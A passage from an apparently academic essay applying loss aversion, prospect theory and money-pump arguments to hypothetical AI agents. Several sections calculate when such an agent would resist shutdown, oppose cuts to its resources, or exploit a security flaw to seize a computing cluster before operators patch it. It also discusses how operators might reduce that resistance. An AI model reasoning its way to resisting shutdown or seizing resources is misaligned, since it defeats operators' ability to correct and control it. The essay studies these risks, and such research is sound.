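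This depends on treating each course of the game as a separate outcome that Sia may care about. If she cares only about whether she ends up alive, playing a round before stopping has no advantage over stopping at once, and it may kill her. She should then play only if she prefers death, and with random desires she is as likely to prefer death as survival. She therefore loses her strong bias towards roulette without gaining one towards survival. Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown is compatible with this, because in their environments staying active usually lets the agent reach many more end states, while in Gallow's game stopping leaves Sia with no further choices, just as death does.

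Gallow thinks these biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. An action can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. He also doubts eliminating humanity would leave Sia with more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. His argument limits what we can infer about an AI system whose goals we don't know, but it gives no reason to expect a different result when the system is keeping choices instead of gaining them.

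### Shutdown and refused expansion

Shutdown may end all of an agent's choices, while an agent that is refused more power can often ask again. The agent in the earlier example may want a cluster next year. If it doesn't have the cluster now, it will be able to buy it then for 2 with probability r. Being without the cluster now therefore lowers its expected utility by 3 − 2r, whether it lost the cluster or never had it. If shutdown would take the cluster away for good, r is 0 and the loss is 3. If the operators refuse a request for the cluster but will probably sell it next year, r might be 0.9, and the loss is only 1.2.

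The chance of a second offer also affects the risks that the agent will take, because it makes the default outcome better. If a failed attempt to hold or seize the cluster would leave the agent with nothing and no further chances, it should make the attempt when the chance of failure is below

(3 − 2r) / 3.

When r is 0, the agent should resist unless failure is certain. When r is 0.9, it should resist only if the chance of failure is below 40 percent, and when r is 1, only if it is below 1/3.

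Operators can make shutdown less final by storing a copy of the system to restart later. If the agent thinks it has a 90 percent chance of returning and buying back the cluster for 2, it expects to lose 1.2 from being shut down, the same as from the refusal. This works only if the agent expects to come back with the same goals. Gallow notes that an agent inclined to preserve its desires may resist being shut down if its operators intend to change them. By its current goals, a restart with different goals may be worth no more than a permanent shutdown.

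A chance to gain power can also be final. Suppose an agent discovers a security flaw that would give it control of the cluster, and knows that its operators will repair the flaw tonight and never sell it the cluster. The cluster is then worth the full 3 to it, and it should accept the same risks as an agent about to lose the cluster forever. If the operators announced the repair in advance, they would give the first agent a reason to act before the deadline, even if it had been content to wait.

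## Two forms of loss aversion: a moving reference point and a utility that counts losses

The agents described so far had other reasons for defending power harder than they sought it, but people often seem to mind the loss itself. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory models this with a value function, which assigns a number to each gain or loss.

The curve of this function has a kink at the reference point, because it is steeper just below that point than just above it. It also flattens in both directions, so each further unit gained adds less value and each further unit lost does less damage. Psychologists call this flattening diminishing sensitivity. A common version of the function is

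v = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v = −λ·x^0.88 for a loss of x.

The exponent is Tversky and Kahneman's estimate from 1992. The number λ measures loss aversion, and Wakker puts the usual estimate at about 2. With λ at 2, gaining 5 units adds 4.1 to utility and losing 5 subtracts 8.2. Gaining another 5 adds only 3.5, and losing another 5 subtracts only 6.9.

Diminishing sensitivity makes an agent cautious about gains and bold about losses. It prefers a certain gain of 5 units (worth 4.1) to an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing (worth 3.8). But it prefers an even chance of losing 10 or nothing (worth −7.6) to a certain loss of 5 (worth −8.2). An agent with square-root utility would choose the certain option both times. In prospect theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities, which is a separate departure from expected utility.

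### Fixed and moving kinks

As O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) note in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, expected utility theory does not restrict the shape of the utility function, so it allows a kink that stays in one place. In Wakker's simple example of a kink that can move, utility is r + x if the agent ends x units above its reference point r, and r − λx if it ends x units below. The table applies this formula, with λ = 2, to the agent that could end with 9, 4 or 0 units of power.

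| | Kink at 4 | Kink at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of ending with 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Utility of ending with 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Utility of ending with 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Highest acceptable chance of failure | 5/13 | 5/9 |

If the kink stays at 4, perhaps because the agent's main task needs 4 units, the agent accepts a chance of failure of up to 5/13, or 38 percent, whether it is trying to reach 9 or to stay there. If the kink moves with the agent's holdings, the agent still accepts up to 5/13 to gain the power but up to 5/9, or 56 percent, to keep it. Diminishing sensitivity, with the exponent of 0.88, widens the gap a little, and the two limits become about 38 and 60 percent.

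The moving kink also reverses choices that involve no risk. Suppose that getting or keeping the 5 extra units takes effort that lowers the agent's utility by 7, and that the agent doesn't count effort as a loss. If it starts with 4 units, it won't make the effort, because gaining 5 more would raise its utility by only 5, but if it starts with 9, it will, because losing 5 would lower its utility by 10. With a kink fixed at 4, it would refuse both times.

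Rabin's calibration theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a moving kink. With λ equal to 2, the agent refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at every level of wealth, yet it accepts an even chance of losing $168 or winning $340. O'Donoghue and Sprenger retell how the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer can't give both answers if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach. An agent with a moving kink and λ equal to 2.5 can, provided it judges the hundred bets by their total. It refuses one bet because losing $100 counts as much as gaining $250, which is more than the $200 it could win, and it accepts a hundred because they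 bring in $5,000 on average and very rarely end in a loss.

Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) tested for a moving reference point in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In one experiment, they gave some students a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students, the choosers, whether they would rather receive a mug or various sums of money. The median seller wanted $7.12, but the median chooser preferred the money once it reached $3.12. Students who had to buy a mug with their own money would pay $2.87.

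Comparing sellers with choosers is more informative than the usual comparison of sellers with buyers. Sellers and choosers both end up with either the mug or the money, so being better off can't explain the sellers' higher price. At $5, the typical seller kept the mug and the typical chooser took the cash. The small gap between choosers and buyers suggests that the students minded giving up money much less than giving up the mug. Wakker adds that loss aversion depends a lot on how experimenters frame a choice, and that clear explanations, practice and motivation can reduce it.

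### Expectations as the reference point

The students with mugs presumably measured losses from what they held. In other cases the reference point is much less obvious, and if researchers can choose it after seeing the results, the theory can explain almost anything. Wakker notes that Harry Markowitz, whom economists usually credit with the first clear account of reference dependence, saw this problem in 1952.

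The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, use a person's recent expectations as the reference point. Someone who expected a salary of $50,000 treats $40,000 as a loss, and someone who expected to pay $30,000 in tax treats a bill for $20,000 as a gain. If w is the outcome and r the reference point, utility is

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r)).

The first term, m(w), is the ordinary utility of the outcome. The function μ adds utility for doing better than expected and subtracts it for doing worse, and it is steeper for losses. If the person expected a lottery, the model compares the outcome with each possible result of the lottery and averages the comparisons. For example, someone who expected either nothing or $100 and receives $50 feels a gain relative to nothing and a loss relative to $100.

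Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 from each unit of power it ends with, plus another 1 for each unit above what it expected and minus 2 for each unit below. If it expected 9 units, ending with 9 is worth 9 and ending with 4 is worth 4 − 10 = −6, a difference of 15. If it expected 4, ending with 9 is worth 14 and ending with 4 is worth 4, a difference of 10. If it thought the two levels equally likely, the difference is 12.5. The agent's current holdings don't affect these values. An agent with 4 units will treat a cancelled increase as a loss if it was counting on the increase, and an agent with 9 units won't treat a cut as a loss if it has long expected one. Operators of such an agent would do well to announce cuts early and avoid promising increases they might withdraw.

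Expectations can also reverse a decision about risk. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who faces an even chance of having to pay $100 and can buy full insurance for $55. If she expected to pay nothing, the $55 is a certain loss, and diminishing sensitivity makes her prefer the gamble. If she expected to buy the insurance, paying for it is neither a gain nor a loss. Going without it then means an even chance of being $45 worse off or $55 better off than expected, so she will insure if she counts losses double. If she expected to face a risk anyway, she is less averse to it. Some evidence for this comes from the television game *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants hold a suitcase containing an unknown prize. Thierry Post and colleagues found that contestants who had just received bad news about their prize turned down better offers to buy them out.

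Because the agent's plans affect what it expects, they also affect what it will do. Suppose it has 9 units and faces a cut to 4. Resisting would stop the cut but lower its utility by 12, which it doesn't count as a loss. If it expects to resist, losing the 5 units would lower its utility by 15, so it resists. If it expects to comply, keeping them would raise its utility by only 10, so it complies. The agent would therefore carry out either plan if it expected to, and Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium. They assume that people choose the best plan they know they will carry out. Here the best such plan is to comply, which gives the agent a utility of 4 instead of 9 − 12 = −3.

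The difference between gaining and keeping disappears if the agent commits to a choice long enough in advance for its expectations to adjust. It then expects whatever it chose, so a certain outcome of w is worth m(w). The agent will give up at most 5 units of utility to end with 9 units of power instead of 4, wherever it starts. Loss aversion still affects risky choices, since a lottery can turn out worse than its average. For very large gambles, Kőszegi and Rabin find that the curvature of m mostly determines how cautious people are and that the reference point matters little.

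### A utility that counts losses

An agent can also be loss-averse without its preferences changing, if it cares about losses themselves. Its utility then depends on the whole history of its power.

Suppose its power starts at p₀ and ends at p_T after any number of rises and falls. Let G be the sum of all the rises and L the sum of all the falls, both written as positive numbers. Final power equals initial power plus the rises minus the falls, so G = (p_T − p₀) + L. If each unit gained counts once and each unit lost counts λ times, total utility is

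G − λL = (p_T − p₀) + L − λL = (p_T − p₀) − (λ − 1)L.

The agent's utility is the net change in its power, minus λ − 1 for every unit it loses along the way, even if it later regains that unit. Since its starting power p₀ is the same for all its options, an agent with λ = 1 cares only about its final power.

The formula gives each history a single number, so an agent that maximizes the expected value of this number satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, with histories taking the place of final states. It also has no reason to abandon its plans halfway, because its past losses are the same under every option it still has.

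With λ equal to 2, rising from 4 units to 9 is worth 5 to the agent, and avoiding a fall from 9 to 4 is worth 10. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it accepts a failure chance of up to 5/13 to gain the power and up to 5/9 to keep it. The agent with the moving kink has the same limits, so an experimenter who tested each choice once couldn't tell the two agents apart. But the agent that counts losses hasn't reversed any preference, because the two choices involve different histories. It compares staying at 4 with rising to 9 when it starts with 4, and staying at 9 with falling to 4 when it starts with 9. It ranks these four histories the same way on every occasion.

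The two agents behave differently when they gain power and later lose it. Suppose operators offer an agent with 4 units a free loan of 5 more. For the agent that counts losses, receiving the units adds 5 and returning them subtracts 10, so the loan is worth −5. It refuses unless it can do something worth more than 5 with the extra units in the meantime. An agent that has a moving kink and considers one step at a time sees a gain of 5 and accepts.

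More generally, if the operators will later take the extra units back with probability ρ, gaining them is worth 5 − 5λρ to the agent that counts losses. It should accept only if ρ is below 1/λ, which is one half here. An agent that cares only about final power would accept at any ρ below 1. If operators often withdraw permissions, an agent that counts losses will be reluctant to ask for new ones. But once it has a permission, it will work harder to keep it than it would have worked to get it.

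Promises reassure an agent that counts losses less than they reassure one that cares only about its final power. If the second kind of agent fully trusts its operators to restore its power after a short test, it has practically no reason to resist. But the agent that counts losses incurs a penalty of 5 when its power drops from 9 units to 4, even if it then returns to 9. If failed resistance would permanently leave it with nothing, it should resist whenever the chance of failure is below 5/18, or about 28 percent. Without the promise, that limit would be 5/9, so the promise halves it but can't reduce it to 0. Operators could avoid the problem by running the test on a copy, provided the agent doesn't count the copy's losses as its own.

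### Rewards for changes of state

Adding up values for gains and losses is familiar in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A distant goal may give the program too little guidance at first, so designers often add smaller rewards for steps toward it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state.

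They showed that the designer can safely assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and reward a move from state s to state s′ with

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is again the weight of a reward one step later. If γ is 1, the reward is the change in potential. Over a series of moves the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the last minus the first, so a path that returns to its starting point earns nothing extra. If γ is below 1, a loop earns the same extra reward as waiting in place for the same number of steps. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare these rewards to a force such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one place to another doesn't depend on the route. Over an endless future with discounting, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so these rewards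 don't affect what it should do.

Other added rewards can draw the agent away from its original goal. In lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a bicycle moves along a row of positions toward a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point for each move that stops short of the goal. A designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal and nothing for moves away. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point from each round trip and does better by repeating it forever than by finishing. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move back, each round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

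The same thing happened in an experiment that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The bicycle with the one-sided bonus corresponds to an agent that counts gains of power and ignores losses, so λ is 0. A round trip from 4 units of power to 9 and back gives this agent a net utility of 5, so it will want to lose and regain power repeatedly if it can. The same trip gives a net utility of 0 when λ is 1 and −5 when λ is 2. Each of these agents is coherent over histories. The bicycle's designers didn't want it to circle, but circling earns it more of the reward they gave it than reaching the goal would.

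*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that if designers can't rule out any environment in advance, rescaling the reward and using a potential are the only ways to change it without risking a change in the best policy. Jenner and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to added rewards even when designers know that certain moves are impossible, provided the agent can have separate actions for reaching different next states. The extra penalty for losses doesn't come from a potential, because a round trip incurs it and staying in place doesn't, so it must change the best policy in some environments, as it did when the agent refused the free loan. A developer could build in such a penalty by accident, for instance by subtracting points whenever a system's available memory falls and giving none back when it recovers. It's less certain that the trained system would then care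 about losses, since a system doesn't always come to value what its developers rewarded.

### Whether any history may have its own utility

Once we can assign utilities to histories, any behaviour may seem to count as coherent. If so, knowing that a loss-averse agent is coherent doesn't help us predict what it will do.

The philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice whose preferences are circular. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. With four outcomes instead of three, the circle disappears. Anyone with circular preferences could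 distinguish outcomes this way, so without some limit on such distinctions, the requirement of transitivity rules nothing out.

Like Gustafsson, Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it can be reasonable to prefer one to the other. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) considers philosophers who hold that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger. Extreme Humeans stop there, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. But a moderate Humean who condemns circular preferences has to say when two outcomes are the same. If that depends on what it is reasonable to care about, she must admit that some single preferences are unreasonable. Maurice's outcomes may still count as different, since avoiding cowardice is a plausible thing to care about. It would be harder to justify treating a mug obtained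 on a Tuesday as a different outcome from an identical mug obtained on a Wednesday.

Wakker makes a similar argument about money. He says expected utility theory mathematically allows outcomes that differ according to whether the money is in your left or right hand, or whether the minute is odd or even. Economists have no use for such outcomes, and he doesn't think it rational to care about them. He says the same about gains and losses from a shifting reference point. O'Donoghue and Sprenger give a more practical reason for describing outcomes as final wealth. Doing so lets economists use the same utility function for investment, insurance and gambling.

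Caring about having lost power can be reasonable, depending on what the loss involves. People mind being robbed more than never having been rich, and they have reasons besides the money, such as fear, broken plans and being wronged. An agent might likewise object to losing 5 units because its operators broke a promise or it had to abandon a project. But if we have already counted all such effects and the agent still gives up 5 units of utility to avoid a cut that its operators will fully reverse, it cares about the mere fact that its power once fell. Wakker's objection seems right in that case, though the axioms allow the preference, and an AI system might have it whether or not we find it reasonable.

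The charge of emptiness is easier to answer, because the formula for total utility doesn't let us give every history whatever value we like. Its only free number is λ, which a pair of choices is enough to fix. If an agent gives up twice as much to keep 5 units as to gain them, λ is 2. The agent must then refuse a free increase that its operators are more likely than not to take back, unless it can make good use of the units in the meantime. If it accepts, this utility function is wrong. The charge would apply if we then invented a special value for that history, but we don't have to.

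Loss aversion requires the starting point, or what the agent expected, to matter, but it doesn't require preferences that shift with the starting point. If an agent weighs a loss more than a gain between the same two final states, no utility function over those states can describe it, and it will look reference-dependent to an observer who records only final states. Its preferences over histories can still be fixed and fully coherent if losses are part of the outcomes it cares about. Offering an agent extra power for a week, with nothing to do with it and a small payment for accepting, would help distinguish the two kinds of agent. An agent that counts losses would refuse, while one whose reference point simply moves with its holdings would accept.

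## When loss-averse preferences can be exploited

A money pump needs an agent that keeps trading, and loss aversion makes an agent reluctant to trade. A loss-averse agent whose reference point moves with its holdings may therefore be hard to exploit this way, even though it ranks the same final states differently at different times.

Suppose an agent has 10 processors and 10 units of storage. Relative to what it currently holds, each unit it gains adds 1 to its utility and each unit it loses subtracts 2. If a trader offers 5 units of storage for 5 processors, the swap is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to the agent, so it refuses. If it instead had 5 processors and 15 units of storage, it would refuse the opposite swap for the same reason. Unlike Dixit's firm, it keeps what it has even though switching is free. The trader can get it to trade only by offering much better terms, such as 11 units of storage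 for the 5 processors, which is worth 11 − 10 = +1. But the trader can't then reverse the deal, because giving up 11 units of storage for 5 processors is worth 5 − 22 = −17 to the agent.

Longer series of trades don't help the trader. If a series returns the agent to where it started, the values the agent assigns to the trades add up to −(λ − 1) for every unit lost along the way, as they did for round trips. When λ is above 1, at least one trade must therefore have negative value to the agent, and it will refuse that trade. The same is true if the agent values some kinds of power more than others, because the values of its gains and losses in each kind still add up to a negative number.

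An agent that cared less about losses than about gains would be easy to exploit. Like the circling bicycle, it would count each round trip of gaining and then losing the same thing as a net gain, so it would keep paying a small fee to repeat it.

### A pump with three kinds of power

These sums assume that every unit lost hurts the agent equally. In prospect theory, the second unit lost in a trade hurts less than the first, and a trader can take advantage of this. Suppose an agent values gaining 1 unit of any kind of power at 1.0 and gaining 2 at 1.6, while it values losing 1 unit at −1.2 and losing 2 at −1.7. The agent is loss-averse, since each loss outweighs a gain of the same size. The trader offers it three trades in turn. In each trade, the agent gives up 2 units of one kind of power and receives 1 unit of each of the others.

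| | Processors | Storage | Bandwidth | Value of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| After giving up 2 processors | 8 | 11 | 11 | +0.3 |
| After giving up 2 units of storage | 9 | 9 | 12 | +0.3 |
| After giving up 2 units of bandwidth | 10 | 10 | 10 | +0.3 |

Each trade is worth 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 to the agent. If the trader charges a fee that lowers the agent's utility by 0.2 each time, the agent accepts all three trades and ends with the same power it started with, having paid fees worth 0.6 in utility. It will then accept the same three trades again.

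The pump works because the trader takes 2 processors from the agent at once and returns them one at a time. The agent counts losing both together as a loss of 1.7 and regaining each one as a gain of 1.0.

The agent's reference point also has to move to its new holdings between trades. If the agent kept measuring gains and losses from its original 10 units of each kind, the second trade would take it from a position worth +0.3 to one worth 1.6 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.8, and it would refuse. In people, the reference point can move quickly. When Knetsch gave some people mugs and others chocolate bars, a few minutes of ownership were enough to make them reluctant to swap.

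Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, found the same weakness in Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 theory, which extends prospect theory from gambles to bundles of goods. Munro and Sugden's example needs only two goods, because the person values them differently. Gaining one unit of the first good is worth 12 and giving up one unit of the second is a loss of 10, so the person comes out ahead by 2 and makes this swap twice. Reversing both swaps in a single trade brings a gain of 17 and a loss of 14, so the person comes out ahead by 3. The loss of 14 is for two units of the first good, and is barely more than the loss of 13 for one unit. Munro and Sugden conclude that cycles are possible when diminishing sensitivity to losses outweighs loss aversion.

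If people had such preferences, markets could produce what Munro and Sugden call an "endless pass-the-parcel circulation of goods", limited only by the costs of trading. They know of no evidence that this happens. They add that diminishing sensitivity to losses isn't needed to explain how people trade when there is no risk, and that it can have other strange consequences. For example, someone whose income fell slightly might cut back on only one good and keep buying the usual amount of everything else.

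The usual estimates for prospect theory also make the pump very hard to build. With an exponent of 0.88 and λ equal to 2, losing n units at once reduces value by 2n^0.88, while regaining them one at a time adds n. The gains outweigh the loss only if n is at least 323. If the same value function applies to every kind of power, the trader needs 324 kinds, because each trade must take 323 units of one kind and return one unit of each of the others. No other series of riskless trades works with fewer kinds. A loss-averse AI system might be exploitable in this way, but to find out we'd need to know both λ and how the system's sensitivity to losses falls with their size.

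### Reference dependence without cycles

Munro and Sugden replace diminishing sensitivity to losses with a condition that directly excludes cycles. If an agent is willing to move from x to y through a series of trades, it must not strictly prefer x once it holds y. This rules out money pumps, so they are not an objection to the theory. Munro and Sugden defend the condition on psychological grounds, arguing that people are reluctant to leave the status quo, as every step of a cycle requires.

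One of their examples shows how an agent can meet this condition and still depend on a reference point. In a simple version of their formula, an agent that holds r₁ and r₂ units of two kinds of power values having x₁ and x₂ units at

u = 1 / (r₁^1.5/x₁ + r₂^1.5/x₂).

With 4 units of each kind, the agent values its position at 0.25 and refuses to swap it for 9 units of one kind and 1 of the other, which it values at 0.11. With 9 and 1, it values its position at 0.25 and refuses to swap it for 4 and 4, which it now values at 0.14. Although these preferences shift with the agent's position, the sum √x₁ + √x₂ gives a fixed ranking. Every trade the agent accepts keeps this sum the same or raises it, and any trade it strictly prefers raises it. No series of trades can therefore return the agent to its starting point minus a fee, because the sum would have to fall.

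The formula also matters to operators who want to replace one kind of power with another. An agent with 4 units of each kind refuses to move to 9 and 1 in one step, although the square roots of the two amounts add up to 4 in both positions. Its reluctance almost disappears when a trade is tiny, so a patient trader could move it very close to 9 and 1 through many small trades by offering a little extra each time. An agent with a kink at its reference point would resist even tiny trades unless the terms were clearly in its favour.

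### Agents that look ahead

The agent in the three-way pump considers only one trade at a time. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows the whole series of offers beforehand, since it isn't necessarily irrational to lose to someone who knows more than you do. An agent who knows the series can reason back from the last offer.

Suppose the agent with 10 units of each kind of power knows that the trader will offer the three trades once each. After the first two trades, it would accept the third and be back where it started, less the fees. So after the first trade, when it has 8 processors and 11 units each of storage and bandwidth, it would foresee that accepting the second trade leads to a net gain of 2 processors and a loss of 1 unit each of storage and bandwidth. From that position, it values this change at 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8 before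 fees, so it would refuse the second trade. It should therefore make the first trade, which is worth 0.3 before the fee, and then stop.

Foresight protects the professor with circular preferences from the dean's three trades in much the same way, but Gustafsson also describes a money pump that works on a professor who looks ahead. She holds contract A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean first offers to leave her alone with A for a small fee. If she declines, he offers B in exchange for A, and if she declines that, he offers C in exchange for A. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. Declining B would therefore lead to C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. She foresees that declining to pay the fee would lead to B, and she prefers A less the fee to B. So she pays to keep a contract she could have kept for nothing by declining every offer. In a longer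 version, she pays more than a million dollars.

This pump doesn't work on the agent with three kinds of power. The agent would hold 10 units of each kind throughout the series, so it would judge every offer from the same reference point. Its preferences form a cycle only when it moves from one position to the next, which changes its reference point.

An agent of this kind is safe from any series of offers it can refuse, provided it looks ahead, prefers more to less, and measures gains and losses from its present holdings. At the last offer, it can keep what it has, so it accepts only something it considers at least as good. At the offer before that, refusing leads to a result at least as good as what it has, so it accepts only if accepting leads to something at least as good as that result. The same reasoning applies back to the first offer, so the final result must look at least as good,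 from its starting point, as its original holdings. Because it prefers more to less, it can't end with those holdings minus a fee. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a pump that a persistent exploiter can use against people with circular preferences even when they look ahead. Persistence wouldn't help against this agent, since it could refuse every repeated offer too.

A loss-averse agent loses its protection if someone can change its holdings without its consent. The earlier agent, for example, has 4 units of power and a moving kink, and it counts losses double. Its operators are going to lend it 5 more units for a month, whether it wants them or not. At the end of the month, it can return them without penalty or keep them by doing work that lowers its utility by 7. By then it will be used to having 9 units, so returning 5 will seem like a loss of 10, and it will do the work. Judged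 from its present position, however, the 5 extra units are worth only 5, so keeping them leaves it 2 worse off.

The agent can foresee this, so if somebody offers to cancel the loan for a fee worth 1, it pays. It ends with 4 units less the fee, although it could have ended with all 4 by accepting the loan and returning it. Without foresight, it would have avoided the fee but later done work that it would now refuse to do for the same 5 units. Companies use free trials in much the same way.

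It is less clear whether this makes the agent irrational. Gustafsson holds preferences constant within each decision problem, so his arguments don't directly apply to an agent that expects its preferences to change. A person might reasonably pay to keep away from cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted, and Munro and Sugden note that when people's reference points follow what they are used to, the theory has the same formal structure as models of habit and addiction. *Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether exploitability must prove irrationality by drawing a related comparison with people whose present probabilities conflict with what they expect to believe later. A persistent bookmaker can sell them a series of bets that guarantees a loss. In the case of the loan, losing the fee doesn't show that the agent's preferences at either time were incoherent.

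### Keeping to a plan

The agent could avoid the fee by planning now to return the units and then following through. Gustafsson considers several ways a plan might save an agent from a money pump and rejects all of them as defences. If the agent still prefers to keep the units when the time comes, returning them means acting against a preference that already takes into account everything it cares about. If making the plan changes its preferences, the agent escapes by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable, which suggests that they were flawed. If the plan makes it impossible to keep the units, the agent has used an option that the original problem didn't include, and this option may have its own drawbacks.

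An AI system may well have such an option. For instance, it could set the extra processors to switch off automatically at the end of the month. If setting this up costs it 0.5, it will do that instead of paying a fee of 1. It then loses less, but still pays for something it could have had for free.

An agent might also care about keeping its plans. Gustafsson thinks keeping a plan is irrational once the reasons for making it no longer apply, because having made a plan isn't itself a reason to follow it. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, one that keeps its plans, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because it judges the rationality of each action separately. Even if these arguments are right about what an agent ought to do, a system that reliably kept its plans would be safe from the pump.

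### Separate gambles with one kind of power

If there is only one kind of power and no risk, an agent that prefers more power to less can't be exploited through a cycle of trades, because it will refuse to go from 9 units to 8 whatever its reference point is. Risk makes the agent easier to exploit if it judges each gamble separately, a habit economists call narrow bracketing.

Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, asked people to make these two choices together, using a problem that Tversky and Kahneman had devised in 1981:

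- A, a certain gain of £2.40, or B, a 25 percent chance of gaining £10 and otherwise nothing
- C, a certain loss of £7.50, or D, a 75 percent chance of losing £10 and otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.50. Anyone who chooses A and D therefore gives up £0.10 for certain.

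The common value function explains why. With an exponent of 0.88, λ equal to 2 and no distortion of probabilities, A is worth 2.16 and B only 1.90, while C is worth −11.8 and D −11.4. An agent that values the options separately therefore picks A and D. It makes this mistake because it avoids risk when choosing between gains and seeks risk when choosing between losses. Loss aversion has no effect, because neither choice mixes gains with losses.

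Loss aversion can cause the same kind of mistake without any diminishing sensitivity. Suppose an agent counts losses of processors double. It prefers giving up 2 processors for certain to an even chance of gaining or losing 10, since it values the certain loss at −4 and the gamble at −5. It also prefers an even chance of gaining 20 processors or none to a certain gain of 9. Together, these choices leave it either 18 processors up or 2 down, with equal probability. The opposite choices would have left it either 19 up or 1 down. A trader who took the other side of both deals, and settled both gambles with the same coin toss, would make a certain profit of one processor.

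Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this danger extends well beyond prospect theory. Their proof uses the risk premium, the amount of expected value an agent will give up to avoid a gamble. In the example, the agent would give up as much as 2.5 processors to avoid the even chance of gaining or losing 10. Adding 10 to both results makes the gamble an even chance of 20 or nothing, and the agent won't give up anything to avoid it. Whenever adding a fixed amount to a gamble changes the premium like this, someone can offer the agent a pair of choices in which it gives up expected value to avoid the risk where its premium is high and accepts the same risk where its premium is low. Reversing both choices would leave it with the same overall risk and a higher expected value. The agent can lose any amount up to the difference between the two premiums.

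The only expected-utility maximizers that avoid this problem when they bracket narrowly are those whose attitude to risk is constant at every level. Their utility function is either a straight line or has the form

v(x) = a − b·e^(−rx),

where a, b and r are constants. The coherent agent whose utility is the square root of its power doesn't qualify, since it becomes less cautious as it gains power. It would make dominated choices too if it judged its gambles one at a time. Even an agent that gives almost all its weight to the combined result, and only a little to each gamble on its own, will make a dominated choice in some pair of gambles if its attitude to risk varies. These results concern independent gambles. If the gambles are correlated and the agent ignores this, only a straight-line utility function is safe.

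Rabin and Weizsäcker tested their version of the problem on students in London. Of the 53 who played for real money, 28 percent chose A and D. When the experimenters showed another 45 students the four possible combinations with the payoffs added up, nobody chose A and D. Among students who made the separate choices with imaginary stakes a hundred times higher, 54 percent chose A and D.

In a survey of a representative sample of Americans, again with imaginary money, 66 percent chose the dominated combination in the same problem when they saw the choices separately and 6 percent when they saw them combined. In another problem, with less regular payoffs, the rate fell from 40 percent to 3 percent. The drop was smaller in a problem designed to involve loss aversion. Participants chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and between a certain loss of $500 and an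 even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Half chose nothing in the first case and the chance of losing $1,000 in the second, even though the opposite choices would have given them the same chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise a gain of $100 instead of nothing. When participants saw the combinations, 29 percent still chose the worse one. Narrow bracketing can't explain their choice, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation.

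Assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk, they estimated that 89 percent of the people in the survey bracketed narrowly, with little difference between those who were good at mathematics and those who weren't. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, point out that the older experiments can show that people don't bracket broadly, but not that narrow bracketing explains their choices. Those experiments also reveal little about people who avoid the dominated combination. Ellis and Freeman therefore had people divide budgets between investments, between other people, and between imaginary goods whose value the experimenters fixed. Between 40 and 43 percent behaved consistently with narrow bracketing alone, and at most 15 percent with broad bracketing alone. After adjusting for how much each model could explain by chance, they found that narrow bracketing best described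 73 percent of participants. They suggest that people bracket narrowly as a shortcut, not because they want to, which fits with how often the mistake disappears when somebody adds up the payoffs.

The usual fix is therefore to make the agent consider its choices together, which still allows it to be loss-averse about the total. This might be difficult for an AI system if separate copies of it handle separate requests. Each copy could make a sensible choice about a few processors, but their combined choices could needlessly give up some.

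### Keeping the status quo because preferences are incomplete

In all these explanations, the agent refuses to trade because it prefers what it has. It may instead have no preference either way. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that letting preferences change with a person's possessions treats one person as several agents, which makes it impossible to judge whether that person's decisions make them better or worse off. For example, if the agent with the loan does the work and keeps the extra units, it is 2 worse off by the standards it had with 4 units, but by the standards it has with 9, it is 3 better off than if it had returned them.

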